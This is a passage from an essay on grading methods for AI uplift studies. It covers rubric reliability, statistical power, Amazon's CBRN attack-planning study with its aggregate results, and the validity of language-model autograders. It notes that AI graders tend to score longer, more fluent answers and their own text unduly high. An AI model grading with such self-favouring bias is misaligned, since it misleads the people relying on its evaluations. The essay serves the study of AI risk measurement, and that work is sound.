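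Reducing the number of grades can raise agreement between graders without making the scores more informative. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research agents, compares human and automated judgements of whether a report meets each of many criteria. Moving from three grades to two raised agreement by about 20 percentage points, which *ResearchRubrics* treats as evidence that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good work from bad. But two graders who guess at random agree a third of the time with three equally common grades and half the time with two, so guessing alone would produce a rise of 17 points.

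A rubric can produce a fine-grained total from simple judgements. If graders mark 20 items as present or absent, the total runs from 0 to 20, but no grader has to choose directly between a 13 and a 14.

### Reliability depends on whose work is graded

A rubric's reliability depends on the work being graded. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), four people graded ten students' physics exams and reached an ICC of 0.88. The ICC was 0.92 for the seven students whose work was clearly good or clearly bad, but 0.28 for the three in the middle. Three students are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern is unsurprising because partly correct work is harder to rank.

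A rubric tested on a mixture of novices and experts will therefore look more reliable than it will be in an uplift study that recruits novices with similar backgrounds. In the earlier example, reliability would fall from 0.80 to 0.50 if the standard deviation of participants' true scores were 1 point instead of 2 and the graders made the same errors.

Despite the fall, recruiting similar participants can increase power. To detect a gain of one point, the uniform group would need only about 34 people per arm, compared with about 86 for the mixed group, because its scores vary less overall. The factor of 1 ÷ reliability shows how much a study would gain from perfect grading of the same participants, not which participants to recruit.

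### Amazon's study

The study by Gupta and colleagues is a large-scale example of these choices. Its 527 participants planned simulated attacks in four weapon domains, and those in the AI groups used an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. In each domain, one group planned only without the model, one planned only with it, and one used it on the second day to revise its first-day plans. The first session lasted six hours and the second four.

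Gupta and colleagues distinguish two effects. Generative uplift is the difference between plans people wrote with the model from the start and plans they wrote without it. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when people use the model to revise their own plans.

Technical experts rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and also estimated the probability, from 0 to 100%, that each part of a plan and the whole plan would succeed. Experts on the tactics of violent groups made similar estimates for the operational side. The graders did not know who had used the model. They had to judge each part as if all earlier parts had succeeded, which prevents one early mistake from lowering every later score, as happened under OpenAI's forfeit rule.

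In Gupta and colleagues' study, two technical and two operational experts graded every plan. If two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on a probability, another expert graded the plan. Plans therefore received four to six ratings, but only technical experts rated accuracy, so each accuracy score is based on only two or three ratings. If a single expert's reliability is 0.5, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.67, the average of three 0.75, and the average of four 0.8. The paper reports no reliability coefficient, so readers can't tell how much grader error reduced the study's power.

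Uplift counted as material only if, on the same measure, the difference was significant at the 5% level in a rank test with a Bonferroni correction and the gain was at least 10% of the scale's range. Both conditions had to hold for generative and revisionist uplift.

Gupta and colleagues also used supporting criteria. Experts rated the model's instructions on a four-point scale, from far short of expert level to beyond it, and a domain exceeded the threshold if at least 10% of ratings were in the top two categories. The average estimated probabilities of success had to exceed thresholds based on past plots. For these averages, the researchers used whichever panel of experts gave the lower figure:

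| Domain | Material uplift | Instructions at expert level or above | Successful delivery (threshold) | Mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The radiological domain was the only one that showed material uplift and the only one where both estimated probabilities exceeded their thresholds. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the criteria in a repeat of the tests.

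The four-point scale did not separate the domains, because all four passed easily. There was also no control group to compare the scores with, so they can't show uplift. Another criterion required more than 70% of plans written with the model to involve technical instruction from it. It did not separate the domains either, because the figure was at least 96% in each.

Some effects did not meet the rule. In the chemical domain, revising plans with the model improved their operational side but not their technical side. In at least one domain, generative and revisionist results were significant in opposite directions. A rule that requires both kinds of result will miss a model that helps people only to start a plan or only to improve one.

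The correction for multiple tests also reduces power. The biological comparison had 49 people who planned with the model from the start and 90 who planned without it, which gives about as much power as 63 people in each arm. A single one-sided test at 5% would have 90% power to detect a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. Correcting for 20 tests, for example, would raise the minimum detectable effect to about 0.73 standard deviations.

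### The rule that gains must reach a tenth of the scale

The rule requires a gain of one point on an 11-point scale, but 10 percentage points on a probability scale. These are very different requirements when experts consider success unlikely.

For biological plans that people wrote with the model, technical experts put the average probability of mass casualties at 2.6%. Even if they had rated every control-group plan at zero, the gain from the model would have been only 2.6 points, too small to meet the rule. If the control group's plans had averaged 0.5%, the increase to 2.6% would have been fivefold but still immaterial under the rule. The technical experts' estimates for successful delivery in the biological and nuclear domains were all below 10%, so gains on those measures could not have met the rule either.

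The rule also conflicts with another of Amazon's criteria. For biological attacks, the study sets the threshold for concern at an average mass-casualty probability of 4%. If a model raised this probability from zero to 9%, the result would be more than twice the threshold but would not count as material uplift under the rule.

There are good reasons for a rule of this kind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers decide before the analysis how large an effect must be to matter in practice, because a statistically significant difference can be trivial. A fixed rule also prevents developers from explaining away an unwelcome result. A rule based on ratios would be too sensitive to single plans at such low values. In a group of 45 plans, one plan that experts rated at 60% would raise the average by 1.3 percentage points, from 0.5%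 to 1.8%.

These reasons support requiring a minimum gain, but not setting it at the same share of every scale. The difference between 0.5% and 2.6% would matter a great deal if the estimates were trustworthy, because the possible harm is large. For probabilities, researchers could instead set the minimum as an odds ratio, plus a small absolute gain to prevent a few unusual ratings from deciding the result. They could also ask experts to choose between ranges such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, which would put more of the scale's levels where the plans score.

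Better scales would not resolve the disagreement between the panels. Operational experts put the average probability of mass casualties from the same biological plans at about 20%, more than seven times the technical experts' figure. Averaging the two panels' figures, which gives about 11%, would have put the biological domain above the 4% threshold, but the domain would still have missed the threshold for successful delivery. The adjudication rule does little to catch such disagreements, even within a panel, because one expert can say 1% and another 25% without triggering a third rating.

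### One expert, a panel or an automated grader

A panel costs several times as much as a single expert, so researchers increasingly consider autograders, language models that score work against a rubric. The next table shows how much averaging can help. The figures for single graders from Li and colleagues follow from the Spearman–Brown formula, and those for research reports come from *DEER* (2025), a test of AI agents that write expert reports.

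| Graders | Work graded | ICC, single grader | ICC, average of panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people | Answers to open-ended questions | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 12 people | Summaries | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 6 AI models | Answers to open-ended questions | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 6 AI models | Summaries | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 5 AI models | Research reports | 0.48 | 0.82 |

None of this work is in biology, and the models in the study by Li and colleagues date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. But a single AI grader with a reliability of 0.2 would multiply the required sample by five. Raising reliability to 0.8 would take 16 such graders with independent errors, but models trained on similar data probably share many of their errors. Running one model 16 times would be cheaper, but it would repeat that model's systematic mistakes.

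Li and colleagues also show that an overall agreement figure can mislead. The panel of AI models had an ICC of 0.94 across all six types of material because the models agreed on easy material, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing. They agreed much less on open-ended work, which attack plans more closely resemble.

For biology, the evidence comes mainly from RAND. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) report preliminary signs that an autograder matches human experts on rubrics for laboratory protocols, but say that firm conclusions need a more rigorous study. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) used the average grade from three doctoral-level biologists as the correct score for each of 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's grades differed from the correct score by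 an average of 12% of the scale (95% confidence interval 9% to 16%), compared with 19% for three research assistants with little training in biology. In the most cautious analysis, the gap between GPT-4.1 and the research assistants was only 1.5 percentage points and not statistically significant.

On a second biology task, where AI agents' work was scored from 0 to 6, GPT-4.1's average error was 4% of the scale. Only one expert had graded each piece of work, so the error is relative to one person's judgement. Dev and colleagues estimate that the autograder took less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-expert graders did.

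These results are encouraging, but they don't show that an autograder can replace an expert. The comparison included non-experts and weaker autograders, but not another biologist. A small language model wrote the 48 answers, and an autograder may be less accurate on long plans written by people. The choice of model also matters, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores differed from the biologists' average by 26% of the scale with the same rubric.

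Average error is also a poor guide to reliability unless readers know how much the work varies. In the study by Li and colleagues, the AI panel's average differed from the human average by about 10% of the scale both for summaries and for judgements of whether sentences have similar meanings, but the ICC was 0.58 for the summaries and 0.91 for the sentence judgements. The summaries were more alike in quality, so the same error hid more of the differences between them.

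Agreement on totals is even weaker evidence. *LabCompiler* (2026), which describes a system that turns laboratory protocols into instructions for people and machines, compared automated scores with experts' scores on a 30% sample. The averages differed by no more than 1.8 percentage points on any task. But an autograder can match the experts' average exactly while scoring half the plans far too harshly and the other half far too generously.

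More detailed instructions don't always help. Dev and colleagues found that one plain rubric usually beat methods that rewrote it or broke it into parts. Scoring items one at a time helped weaker models, but not GPT-4.1, on the biology questions. In *DEER*, splitting the rubric into many small items lowered the correlation with human judgements. Adding experts' guidance on how to apply the items produced the highest correlation, so experts' time may be better spent writing guidance than grading every report.

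An autograder that favours the AI arm is the greatest danger in an uplift study. Li and colleagues review earlier research which found that language models tend to give higher scores to longer and more fluent answers, and unusually high scores to text they wrote themselves. Plans from the AI arm are likely to have all three features, so the grader should at least be a different model from the one under test.

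Researchers also need to compare automated and expert scores separately in each arm, using enough plans to detect a bias that could explain the result. GPT-4.1's average error of 12% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If experts regrade 30 plans from each arm, the check has 90% power only for a bias of about 1.1 points or more in favour of one arm. The largest gain in OpenAI's study was 0.88 points, so the check could miss a bias big enough to create the whole effect.

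*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, asks developers to state whether they validated an autograder against human experts, who those experts were and how closely the scores agreed. The standard does not cover uplift trials, but readers of those trials need the same information for each arm. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could produce first scores for experts to check. This would save time, but experts who see the AI's score first may choose one closer to it, so the two scores would no longer be independent. Experts should therefore grade the plans used to check the autograder before seeing its scores.
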